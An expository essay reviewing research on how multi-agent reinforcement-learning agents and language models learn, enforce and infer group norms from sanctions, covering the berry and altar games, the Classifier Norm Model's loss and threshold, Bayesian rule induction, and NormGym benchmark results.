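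The researchers then kept the estimate at 60 percent but made it much less certain, equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Seeing a single non-punisher now lowered a member's estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 percent, below the break-even point, whereas it would have lowered the confident member's estimate only to 59 percent. Groups in which 90 percent of interactions were silly did better under this uncertainty. About three quarters of them still existed after 250 important interactions per member, with about 50 members left on average. Where silly rules were rarer, even the groups that survived lost most of their members.

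When the true share of punishers was only 40 percent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster than groups with few. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage because members are better off leaving a group with so few punishers.

Köster and colleagues argue that the two models are similar because silly rules give agents more information in both. In the earlier model, agents learn how willing other members are to punish, and in the berry game, they learn what happens when they fire at a marked neighbor. In both models, silly rules help only while agents still have something to learn and are a burden afterwards.

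The two studies use "important rule" in slightly different senses, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits others. The taboo on pink berries protects only the agent that obeys it, so both rules in the berry game are silly by this definition.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use punishment as evidence of a rule among people. Men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 meters long and use only dark feathers. One man makes 2.3-meter arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. The researchers take the mockery as better evidence of a rule than the fact that dark feathers serve no practical purpose.

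It is less clear which rule the mockery enforces. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) quotes more of the ethnographers' account. The same man spent years alone after a raid separated him from his group, and his family eats snakes, jaguar and other animals that the village forbids. His neighbors despise him for that and mock his arrows too. When the only deviant breaks several rules, an observer can't easily tell whether the arrows alone would have drawn mockery.

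### What the experimenters supplied

The berry study shows agents learning to enforce and obey a rule they didn't make. The experimenters chose the forbidden colors, and the game detected every violation, marked the violator and rewarded any agent that punished it. Agents in the same world without marks or rewards for punishing learned not to zap. Köster and colleagues say they haven't shown that punishment would evolve, and they call the reward for punishing "hefty".

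The paper compares the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare conduct unlawful but there was no public force to enforce the law. Private citizens could take an outlaw's property, much as an agent in the game gains 35 points when it punishes a violator, who loses 35. The parallel makes the bounty a less artificial model of enforcement under an existing legal order, but it doesn't explain how such an order could arise.

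Köster and colleagues also suggest how such rewards might have arisen among people. People may punish those who fail to punish, or victims may reward anyone who helps them retaliate. The 20-point penalty for hitting an unmarked agent could stand for the disapproval that people face when they punish the innocent. The simulation includes none of these processes; its payoff table sets the rewards and penalties directly. The study therefore leaves open both how a norm could arise and whether enforcement that a designer rewards can be normative.

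Because the study fixes the rule, researchers can classify each zap with certainty as correct or misdirected, which isn't possible in most of the other games. They can then check measures of enforcement against these known answers.

### Letting agents read the rule

Agents in the berry game can find out what is forbidden only by eating it and getting zapped. *Altared Environments*, a 2024 study by Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues, adds an altar, a three-by-three patch of cells in the middle of the map that displays the approved berry color. An agent that steps onto the altar stores the color in a memory slot. The agents don't know at first what the color means and have to learn how it relates to the rewards for punishing.

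The game is a version of Allelopathic Harvest in which the approved color is red. When one agent zaps another, both lose 10 points, but the zapper gains 20 if the target's body is any color other than red. Zapping therefore raises the zapper's expected score whenever the target is more likely than not to be a violator, a lower threshold than the 4/7 in the berry game. An agent that has eaten and turned gray counts as a free-rider and is a legitimate target.

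Trivedi and colleagues compared the altar with a hidden rule, which had the same bounties but no display, and with "free sanctioning", in which zapping didn't change the zapper's reward. Agents failed to settle on a color under free sanctioning, but more than 95 percent of the field ended up one color under both versions of the rule. Groups with the altar earned the most reward throughout training, even though the comparison left out what agents gained or lost by punishing. More of their agents were also red, whereas the hidden-rule groups still had several agents that free-rode or planted other colors.

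Incorrect punishments declined under both versions of the rule. Correct punishments kept increasing when there was an altar, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. The study interprets the increase as a sign that agents had learned to keep free-riders in check, but they may instead have been punishing for the reward. As in Vinitsky and colleagues' version of the game, agents in a nearly uniform field may look like free-riders without having done anything wrong, and here zapping one of them earns 10 points.

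The altar showed red throughout the experiment, so it is also uncertain whether the agents were reading it. An agent could do equally well by learning to zap anything that isn't red, as agents under the hidden rule had to. The altar groups did better, but the experiment didn't test whether agents would follow the altar if it showed a different color.

Hadfield and colleagues describe a later version that deals with this by changing the rule during the game. Seven agents pick apples from six patches in three zones, colored red, blue and green. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so agents can permanently destroy a patch by overpicking. Only one zone is open for harvesting at a time, and when its apples run low, the game opens another and changes the altar's color to match. If all the zones are badly depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire and nobody may harvest. Punishing removes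 the target for 25 steps and takes 10 points from the punisher, who also earns 20 points if the target was harvesting in a closed zone.

Groups with an altar earned significantly more and depleted the patches less than groups under the same changing rule without one. They also punished more violators and fewer innocent agents, and they learned to visit the altar regularly. This is much stronger evidence that agents were using the display, because harvesting in the blue zone is only sometimes an offense, and an agent that had learned only to punish it would often be wrong.

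Whether agents can take this skill to a new world is still an open question. Hadfield and colleagues ask whether agents could learn to punish whatever the altar forbids, so that those trained on poisonous berries would know how to use an altar in an apple orchard. The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay still lists learning what different systems of punishment have in common as a research goal. It also points out that an agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished is limited in how well it can do in an unfamiliar group. An altar could in principle remove that limit, since an agent that already understands altars could obey a new rule without first breaking it.

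In real communities, several institutions may claim to state the rules. In *Normative Modules*, agents built on language models have to work out which institution the rest of the group treats as authoritative. Agents with a component designed for this task identified the right institution faster than agents without it.

Language models have already read about many human norms, so a model that obeys a rule against stealing may be recalling the rule instead of learning it from the group. *Reading the Room* (2026) therefore tests language models on 48 silly norms that are unlikely to appear in their training data, such as a requirement to write more than 400 words. The models have to infer these norms from how a community reacts. Köster and colleagues' agents began with random networks, so any preference they showed for one harmless berry over another had to come from their training.

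## Building agents that learn what the group punishes

In the poisonous-berry and altar studies, the designers chose a rule and rewarded agents for enforcing it. Vinitsky and colleagues wanted the rule to come from the agents. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), gives each agent a component that learns to predict what the group punishes, and rewards the agent for punishing in line with those predictions. The researchers don't specify which conduct is wrong, so a group could enforce a rule nobody intended.

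The agents share only the public record of sanctioning events. Many other methods for getting self-interested agents to cooperate let them see one another's rewards during training. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that this is often impractical. Rival makers of self-driving cars may want to keep their reward functions secret, and human drivers can't broadcast theirs, although they can sanction each other by honking. The public record also has privacy problems, since it includes what each punisher saw.

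### From the public record to a reward for punishing

Each agent has a policy network, which chooses actions, and a separate classifier network, Ψ, which takes one frame of a punisher's view and returns a probability that the punisher will zap. Each agent trains its own classifier, but all the classifiers use the same record, so their predictions should become similar.

Training compares the classifier's output for each context *c* with the decision *z*, which is 1 for a zap and 0 for an opportunity that the agent passed up. The main text of the paper gives the standard cross-entropy loss over *M* events:

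*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

The penalty for each event is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to what happened. If it assigned a zap a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the agent zapped and 2.3 if it didn't. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

The agent then applies the classifier to its own view. When it has another agent in range, the classifier scores the frame just before its decision, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as disapproval. The policy receives this yes-or-no verdict as an extra input. If the agent zaps, it also gets a pseudoreward, an internal reward that the designer adds to shape learning and leaves out of the agent's score:

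Ω = +α if the agent zaps and Ψ ≥ 0.5

Ω = −β if the agent zaps and Ψ < 0.5

Ω = 0 if the agent doesn't zap

The policy learns to maximize the discounted sum of its ordinary rewards and the pseudoreward Ω. Training toward this goal doesn't change the classifier, so an agent can't earn pseudoreward by distorting its own predictions.

| Setting | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with two types of pollution |
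|---|---|---|
| Reward for food | 1 or 2 per berry | 1 per apple |
| α, for a zap the classifier endorses | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| β, for a zap it doesn't endorse | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Runs with the classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Runs without it | 20 | 10 |

Vinitsky and colleagues tried three pairs of values for α and β in the berry game and two in Clean Up, and chose the smallest pair in each.

Because the policy receives the verdict, an agent can tell before it fires whether it will gain α or lose β. In the poisonous-berry game, agents had to learn to recognize the mark on a violator, but here they only have to learn what one extra input means. An agent that ignored the verdict would gain pseudoreward on average only if the classifier disapproved of more than β/(α + β) of its targets, a threshold of two thirds in both games.

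The pseudoreward for an endorsed zap in the berry game is much smaller than the reward for a berry, but it still matters because berries are scarce. A site ripens on each step with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its color. In an evenly mixed field, about 0.12 berries ripen per step for sixteen agents to share, or one per agent every 130 steps, so an endorsed zap gives an agent about as much reward as 20 steps of eating. The penalty of 0.4 for zapping a blameless neighbor is less than the value of any berry, so an agent still gains if the zap wins it even one extra berry. In Clean Up, it would need to win more than two extra apples.

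Nothing in Ω rewards an agent for obeying the rule or penalizes it for leaving a violation unpunished. An agent learns to obey only because others zap it when it breaks the rule.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Whether this design can work depends on a detail in the appendix. Suppose agents zap at 3 percent of their opportunities overall, but at 6 percent when the target is gray and 1 percent when it is red. With the loss above, the best possible output for a context is how often agents zap in that context, so a perfectly trained classifier returns 0.06 for gray and 0.01 for red. Both are far below 0.5, so the verdict would always be approval. Agents would lose β for every zap, and the pseudoreward would teach them not to punish.

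The appendix describes a different loss. From each 100-step stretch of training, the algorithm randomly draws 32 punished events and 1,024 unpunished ones and averages the two groups separately:

*L* = −λ [(1/32) Σ log Ψ(*c*) over punished events + (1/1024) Σ log(1 − Ψ(*c*)) over unpunished events]

The constant λ is 0.01 and only scales the loss. The outcome changes because the two groups now carry equal weight, so a single punished event counts as much as 32 unpunished ones. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) explains that this kind of reweighting is a common remedy when one class is rare, because many people believe that standard algorithms favor the majority class.

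Let *r* be the share of opportunities in a given context at which agents zap, and *b* the share across all contexts. The best possible output under the new loss is

Ψ(*c*) = (*r*/*b*) / [*r*/*b* + (1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*)]

Here *r*/*b* is how over-represented the context is among punished events, and (1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*) is the same for unpunished ones. The output is 0.5 exactly when *r* equals *b*. With a base rate of 3 percent, gray agents now score 2/(2 + 0.97), or about 0.67, and red agents score 0.33/(0.33 + 1.02), or about 0.25. A well-trained classifier therefore labels a context "disapproved" if agents punish it more often than average, even if they leave it unpunished 94 percent of the time. *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference* (2024) gives the general result that if errors are weighted by the inverse of how common the example's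 class is, the best cutoff for the ordinary probability is the base rate.

The verdict thus reflects how contexts differ from one another and gives little information about how much punishment there is. If all agents became twice as likely to zap in every context, the scores would hardly change. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) calls the underlying property "prior invariance", meaning that how much more likely an input is in one class than in the other doesn't depend on how common the classes are.

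A second consequence is that an ideal classifier always disapproves of something, unless agents punish at exactly the same rate in every context. An early version of the CNM paper warns that the classifier could end up approving or disapproving of everything. With the balanced loss, this should happen only if training goes badly or if punishment is unrelated to what is in the frame.

### How a weak pattern grows

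Early in training, agents zap more or less at random, but some contexts will attract slightly more zaps than others. Suppose half the targets in range are gray and half are red, and agents zap the gray ones 3.5 percent of the time and the red ones 2.5 percent. The ideal scores are then 0.54 and 0.45. These are close, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the pseudoreward depends only on which side a score is on. In the berry game, zapping a gray agent therefore earns the full reward of 0.2, and zapping a red one incurs the full penalty of 0.4. Agents start to zap gray targets more and red ones less, which makes the record more lopsided, so the next round of training pushes the two scores further apart.

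This is what Vinitsky and colleagues mean when they say the agent magnifies norms that happen to occur in early exploration. The initial pattern could be an accident. In the example, a sample of 32 punished events would contain about 19 gray targets and 13 red ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance even if agents zapped both equally. Training averages over many samples, so most chance gaps cancel out, but one that lasts long enough to influence the agents' behavior may become a real norm.

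The pattern could also come from competition over berries. Since the agents found near ripe berries are mostly gray, competitive zaps would fall mainly on gray agents, and the classifier could learn a rule against free-riding from what was only competition for food. It could equally learn to recognize the berry and ignore the agent's color, and the pseudoreward would then encourage agents to fight over food. The paper lists "zap when competing over berries" as a simple pattern that the classifier may have learned.

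The loss doesn't favor the majority's color, because it compares rates per opportunity. A group that mostly plants red could therefore end up with a rule against red if it happened to punish red planters slightly more than others. But that rule would tend to destroy the red majority as agents gave up planting red, whereas a rule against a minority color makes the field more uniform. This may partly explain why groups end up near a single color. Vinitsky and colleagues say they don't have a complete explanation of how their design selects and stabilizes an outcome.

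### What the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues measured how well the classifiers had learned using balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on punished events and on unpunished ones. If agents use 3 percent of their opportunities to zap, a classifier that never predicts a zap is right 97 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent. In the example with rates of 6 and 1 percent, even the best classifier would reach a balanced accuracy of about 71 percent.

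Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier at the point where balanced accuracy had passed 90 percent in a trial run. If agents zap at 3 percent of opportunities, and a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of the zaps and 90 percent of the non-zaps, then agents zap at about 22 percent of the opportunities it flags and 0.3 percent of the rest. At that accuracy, punishment is highly predictable from a single frame, although agents still don't zap most of the flagged targets.

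The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence of a norm than it may seem, because agents earn pseudoreward for doing what the classifier predicts, which can itself raise accuracy. Vinitsky and colleagues observed this effect, as accuracy settled quickly once agents adjusted their punishment to match the predictions. They also trained a classifier whose predictions had no influence on the agents, which is more informative about whether there was a pattern to discover.

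In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common color took up more than half of the field on average when agents had the classifier. Groups with the classifier also earned more, not counting the pseudorewards, so the extra berries must have outweighed what the agents lost through punishment. A bare majority for one color would add few berries by itself, because the number that ripen depends on the sum of the squares of the color shares. Compared with an even mix, a field split 50/25/25 produces only an eighth more berries, while one split 80/10/10 produces about twice as many.

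The average also combines runs that ended in different places. Vinitsky and colleagues plotted each run inside a triangle whose corners represent fields that are all red, all green or all blue. Without the classifier, groups tended to stay closer to the center, where either nobody plants or agents undo each other's planting. The classifier pushed groups toward the corners, and those that reached one mostly stayed there. Nearly all of this movement happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, a few runs drifted slightly and one fell back into complete free-riding.

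No agent prefers blue, and none would be better off with a blue norm than with a red or green one. Assuming equal shares, the average agent's harvest is worth 2.25 times as much in a blue field as in an evenly mixed one, and about 3.4 times as much in a red or green field. If chance alone determined the color, about a third of the runs that settled on one should have settled on blue. A much smaller share would suggest that the agents' tastes influenced the outcome. Vinitsky and colleagues don't report how many runs settled on each color, so it is hard to judge their suggestion that the design tends to select beneficial outcomes over arbitrary ones.

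In Clean Up, groups with the classifier settled on one type of pollution, and their collective return rose significantly. It is less clear how lopsided the pollution had to become, because the published formula for apple growth seems to contain a misprint. Taken literally, it makes apples grow at almost the same rate whatever the agents clean. If the formula should divide by 0.25 instead of multiplying, it matches the paper's description, and no apples grow when the two types are equal. Growth would then reach about a third of its maximum at a 60/40 split and over 80 percent at 70/30. A group could collect most of the benefit while many members still cleaned the wrong type, so success in this game would require less agreement than a single-color berry field does.

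### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the design to see which mattered. They tested each change in ten runs, all in Clean Up, which has fewer agents and is faster to simulate.

In one test, each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions the agent itself had experienced. Groups earned more than those without a classifier but less than those with the public record, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples, which made the learned rule noisier and slower to form. The classifier also still received the punisher's view of the event. The researchers compare this to imagining oneself in the punisher's shoes, but a real victim would have to guess what the punisher saw.

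Another test was meant to check whether the two-to-one ratio matters. It set both α and β to 0.9, and returns fell slightly. But this also cut the penalty from 2.0 to 0.9, so an agent that wins one extra apple by firing against the verdict comes out 0.1 ahead instead of losing 1 overall. The test therefore can't show whether the drop came from the changed ratio or the weaker penalty.

The largest effect came from letting the classifier keep learning. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues froze it partway through by setting its learning rate to zero. Without the freeze, collective return rose sharply and then quickly fell.

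They couldn't establish why, but they suggest two possible reasons. One is that free-riding declines very fast. If agents don't cut back on punishment equally fast, stray zaps will keep hitting cooperative agents, and the classifier will learn to label their behavior as punishable. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned once the relevant examples stop coming. Once a group has suppressed a deviation, agents have no opportunity to punish it or let it pass, so the record has no new examples to keep the classifier labeling it as punishable.

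The relative threshold could explain the first of these. In the earlier example, agents zap gray targets 6 percent of the time and red ones 1 percent, so the base rate is 3 percent if gray agents make up 40 percent of the targets. If the rule works and gray agents fall to 2 percent of the targets, the base rate drops to 1.1 percent. The ideal score for a red agent then rises from 0.25 to 0.48, although nobody treats red agents any differently. Red agents that attract slightly more zaps than others, perhaps because they are standing beside a ripe apple, will now be above the threshold and classified as violators even though they obey the rule, and agents will earn pseudoreward for zapping them. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the early rise and later fall in returns.

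Forgetting would then be only part of the problem. Keeping old events in the training data might help a classifier recognize a deviation that no longer occurs, and would keep the base rate from falling so far. But it would also preserve rules the group had since abandoned. A fixed threshold, such as a punishment rate of 3 percent, would protect those who obey, but the designer would have to decide how much punishment amounts to disapproval.

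The paper is inconsistent about when the freeze happened. Its appendix gives 100 million steps for Allelopathic Harvest and 50 million for Clean Up. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text gives 500 million in an early version of the paper and 50 million in the last. The 500 million figure is probably an error, because the plots for that game end at about 500 million steps and a freeze at that point would have had no effect. The difference between 50 and 100 million matters more, since most of the change in planting took place during that early period.

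Freezing the classifier also limits what later stability can show. Balanced accuracy stayed fairly high afterward, which Vinitsky and colleagues take as a sign that the norm didn't drift much. But after the freeze, the agents were earning pseudoreward for enforcing a fixed rule, much as in the poisonous-berry game, except that the rule came from the group's own earlier punishments. We can't tell whether they would have kept enforcing it if the classifier had kept updating, and the Clean Up test suggests that they might not have. A frozen classifier also can't adapt to a new group, although one reason for proposing a public record was to let self-driving cars learn the driving customs of different cities.

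### Arbitrary and unwanted rules

A process that magnifies early patterns can magnify bad ones as well as good ones. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modeling human societies, which have many such norms. It is less desirable in a system meant for practical use. They add that maintaining even a useful norm takes effort that may not be worthwhile in every application, and that agents learning from people's sanctions could entrench existing biases.

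The classifier could easily learn a bias of this kind. Suppose that half of the agents in the berry game wore hats, and that hat-wearers happened to be zapped slightly more often early on. The classifier would learn to label hat-wearing as disapproved as readily as idleness, because both are visible in the frame and both predict zaps. Agents would then earn pseudoreward for zapping hat-wearers, who could do nothing to avoid it. The learned rule would classify agents rather than their conduct, and a measure such as balanced accuracy would not show this.

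In the games, body color reflects what an agent has recently done, so a rule about color is at least indirectly a rule about conduct. The designers chose that arrangement, and they also chose games in which agents benefit from agreeing on almost any color or type of pollution. The second choice makes a beneficial outcome more likely than it would be in a game where most shared rules were useless or harmful.

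The published tests lack a useful comparison, in which every agent gets the same frozen classifier with a randomly chosen rule, such as "punish anyone who isn't blue". If those groups did as well as the CNM groups, the benefit would come from having any shared rule that agents are rewarded for enforcing, and learning the group's own pattern would add little. The near-uniform fields of the hidden-rule groups in *Altared Environments* suggest that a shared and rewarded rule can be enough, though that study used a different learning algorithm and much larger rewards.

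### What the agents learn and what the designer supplies

CNM agents learn which conduct to punish, but the designer gives them a pseudoreward for punishing what the group punishes. *Altared Environments* describes this pseudoreward as an incentive for agents to copy one another's punishment behavior, which seems accurate. Vinitsky and colleagues present it as an assumption that people and artificial agents are intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of, and cite research on human punishment in support. The assumption may be reasonable for people, but a simulation that starts from it can't explain why anyone would come to enforce norms.

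Other designs divide the problem in a similar way. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) has agents infer rules from others' behavior and then comply with them. It distinguishes learning the rules from being motivated to follow them, and leaves the question of motivation open. In *Normative Modules*, the rival institutions are chieftains who announce which fruit everyone should harvest, and a newcomer's instructions already tell it to "be a good citizen". *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests that an agent could do without a separate classifier or pseudoreward. Hearing about a sanction would become part of the context from which the agent predicts how to act.

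The built-in motive limits what we can infer from the CNM's punishments. Unlike the third parties in Zurich, a CNM agent that zaps a gray neighbor may be doing so for the 0.2 points, and it would zap a red one for the same amount if its classifier had learned the opposite rule. The punishments can still show which rule the group has converged on, which is a real finding because no designer chose that rule, but they don't explain why the agents punish.

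The single-frame classifier also restricts which rules can emerge, because it can learn only those with a visible cue at the moment of decision. For example, the group can't come to share a rule that depends on how much another agent has planted, because only the policy has a memory that could track this. In the last version of their paper, Vinitsky and colleagues propose giving the classifier short video clips from before each sanctioning event.

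A CNM agent would probably still be unable to learn some rules. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can infer the hidden norm of an established community in settings such as a cafe or a clothing store. A single frame could be enough for a norm about where agents may go, if the place is recognizable. Other norms in the collection depend on a global clock or on what an agent has done earlier. If a cafe's regulars object to anyone who orders a second coffee before others have had their first, a customer at the counter looks the same whether or not they are breaking the rule. A CNM agent would see the regulars punish some customers and spare others in identical frames, and would have to treat the difference as noise.

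## Recovering a community's rule from the sanctions it hands out

If a group's punishments follow a rule, a newcomer that sees enough of them should be able to infer the rule and obey it in situations it hasn't met before. A newcomer that had only memorized who was punished and where would fail in a new situation, and no newcomer could infer a rule if the punishments didn't follow one. CNM agents have an easier task because they earn pseudoreward for punishing as their own classifiers predict, whereas a newcomer has to learn from punishment habits that the group formed without it.

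In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use "normative competence" for the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular conduct and adjust one's own behavior. They distinguish it from normative compliance, a commitment to following the community's rules. A pickpocket can have normative competence, knowing exactly what bystanders will tolerate, without being committed to the community's rules.

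The essay points out that when nobody states the rules, a newcomer can still observe which actions members punish and which they avoid even though they would benefit from them. Methods for inferring norms differ mainly in how they use these two kinds of evidence.

### Looking back from a sanction

Early methods inferred norms from punishment. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes an observer that records what other agents do and already recognizes certain acts, such as shouting at someone, as sanctions. The observer looks for sequences of events that often occur shortly before a sanction, using association rule mining, which shops use to find products that customers often buy together. If bystanders in a park keep shouting at people who have just dropped litter, the observer marks littering as a candidate prohibition.

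Obligations are harder to find, because the offense is something that didn't happen. Suppose a waiter shouts at customers who order, eat, pay and leave. Paying and leaving come before every shout, but neither is an offense. The same researchers' method for obligations searches the unpunished visits for longer sequences that include the actions that came before the shouts. If unpunished customers order, eat, pay, tip and leave, the difference is the tip. Often several candidates fit equally well, so the observer asks another agent which one is the norm.

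Methods that infer norms from punishments have little evidence when agents mostly obey. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) therefore combines punishments with evidence from ordinary conduct. Its agents move between the nodes of a graph, and the possible norms are rules such as never visiting a certain node. For each possible norm, the observer calculates the odds that it exists compared with there being no norm. The method also assumes a small chance that any punishment expresses only the punisher's personal values.

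With almost 2,000 possible norms, the method reached an F1 score of up to 0.95, which combines the share of inferred norms that are real with the share of real norms that the observer found. Scores were significantly better when the observer could see punishments. However, the observer must know in advance which plans the other agents can choose from.

### Updating belief in one rule

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* relies on conduct alone. In their Melting Pot world, agents collect apples, clean a river and have marked territories. Each learner assumes that everyone else shares the same norms and otherwise pursues their own reward. When it sees an action, it updates its belief in each candidate rule separately:

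odds after = odds before × P(action | rule) / P(action | no rule)

The agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value to the agent minus a penalty if the action breaks a rule.

Suppose, with made-up values, that an agent comes across an apple in someone else's territory. Taking it is worth 1 more than walking on, but a rule against taking it would lower the value of taking it by 3. Without the rule, the agent walks on with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 27 percent. With the rule, the probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or 88 percent. Seeing the agent walk on therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 3.3. A newcomer that starts 5 percent confident in the rule is 15 percent confident after one such observation and 95 percent confident after five, the threshold at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned. If the next agent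 takes the apple, confidence falls to 76 percent.

Restraint is informative only when the agent was tempted. If walking on were worth 3 more than taking the apple, agents would walk on 95 percent of the time without any rule, and seeing one do so would raise the odds that a rule exists by only about 5 percent.

Nobody punishes anyone in these experiments, so all of the learning comes from compliance and violation. Suppose sanctions were added along the lines of Cranefield and colleagues' model, with bystanders punishing a quarter of violations and a 1 percent chance of punishment for private reasons at any step. A punishment right after an agent takes the apple would then multiply the odds that the rule exists by about 26, and the absence of one would multiply them by 0.75. It would take eleven or twelve unpunished violations to cancel out one punishment.

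In the main learning experiment, three experienced agents practiced five of 68 candidate norms, and a newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that model-free agents need. The comparison favors their newcomer because it starts with a list that includes all the true norms and has a fairly accurate model of its world.

The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83 percent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it believed in were real, roughly four out of thirteen. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from side effects of agents following the real ones. For example, because regular cleaning kept pollution below 55 percent, the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden above that level.

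The newcomer had trouble with one real norm, which required a farmer to pay the agent that cleaned the river. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer was only about 40 percent confident that the norm existed. If others had punished farmers who didn't pay, the newcomer could have distinguished a rule that is hard to follow from no rule.

Groups made up only of learners also converged, without any punishment, on shared rules, many of them useless. These rules wouldn't count as norms under Axelrod's definition, although the agents believed in and complied with them.

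### Fifty arbitrary rules

*NormGym* tests whether language models can do what these purpose-built methods do without being given a list of candidate rules. The model joins five to nine other agents in a small grid world, where it has an errand, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving. A hidden rule applies to every agent, and any agent that breaks it shows a red cross for one step. The model also loses 20 points for each of its own violations, and it earns 10 for reaching a goal. One of the other agents ignores the rule so that the model can observe violations.

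The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, all in the café. At every step it receives a picture and a text description, chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the rule. The researchers then freeze this guess and run six tests for each rule. Three take place in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. In each test, the shortest route breaks the rule. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation, so a newcomer can't pass by standing still.

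The table shows joint success in percent, by family of rules in the café and overall in both settings.

| Rules | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best human | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 100 | 84.8 |
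| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 88 | 91.7 |
| Allocation (11) | Each shirt color has its own door | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 67 | 84.8 |
| All 50, café | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 88 | 90.7 |
| All 50, new settings | | 51.3 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 88 | 88.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its failures came from not having worked the rule out. The models mostly applied what they did learn to new settings. About four people attempted each of 25 of the rules, and the human figures count only the best result for each rule. These figures show that the tests are solvable, but a typical person would probably score lower.

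These three are no longer the newest models, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning did much worse. The researchers trained a separate network on each rule for a million steps, and the better of two designs reached 12.7 percent in the café and 2 percent elsewhere. These agents waited on about 55 percent of steps in the café tests. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the agents completed almost all their errands but still rarely obeyed the rule. The penalties seem to have taught them that moving was risky, but not which moves were forbidden.

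### Learning from one's own punishments

To see how the models learned, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare every written belief with the true rule. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then leveled off, even though the models kept breaking rules and receiving crosses. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw conduct that drew no cross. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

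In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another color group. Between steps 40 and 96 it observed other agents make 173 such moves, none of which drew a cross, but it revised the inference only when it received a cross itself. Every violation in *NormGym* draws a cross, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the inferred rule. The instructions don't make this explicit, but even if the model had assumed that only a quarter of violations draw a cross, 173 unpunished moves should have cut the odds of that rule by a factor of more than 10²¹. A CNM classifier, by contrast, also learns from unpunished conduct.

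How the models receive information may explain part of this pattern. The prompt states in words when the newcomer has a cross, and the newcomer's memory keeps up to five older steps at which it had one. Crosses on other agents appear only in the current picture, so a model that overlooks one, or doesn't write it down, has no record of it later. A fairer comparison would list everyone's crosses in the text. This difference explains the 173 moves less convincingly, since the text gives every agent's position and the model only had to notice that no crosses appeared.

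The researchers also tried to train the missing skill by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules. They tested it on the other 17. Joint success in the café rose from 0 to at most 13.7 percent (7 of 51 tests). The best version was trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule.

Fine-tuning the model on only the second task raised its accuracy at judging moves from 53 to 80 percent, but its joint success stayed at zero. It got better at recognizing violations when asked, but not at using that ability during its errand. None of the fine-tuned versions revised their beliefs much after watching others. It is unclear whether the same training would help a larger model more.

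### Copying and understanding

A newcomer might pass many of these tests without understanding sanctions, simply by copying the other agents, which all obey the rule. To check this, the researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never drew a cross, such as pausing after every step or always using the same door. The model still had a perfect score on six of the rules. It did worse on two rules about forbidden doors, and in one case it inferred a rule about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

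This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't just copying, at least on rules it found easy. The two declines are harder to interpret because the researchers had selected rules with perfect scores, so a rerun might have produced a few failures even without the new habits.

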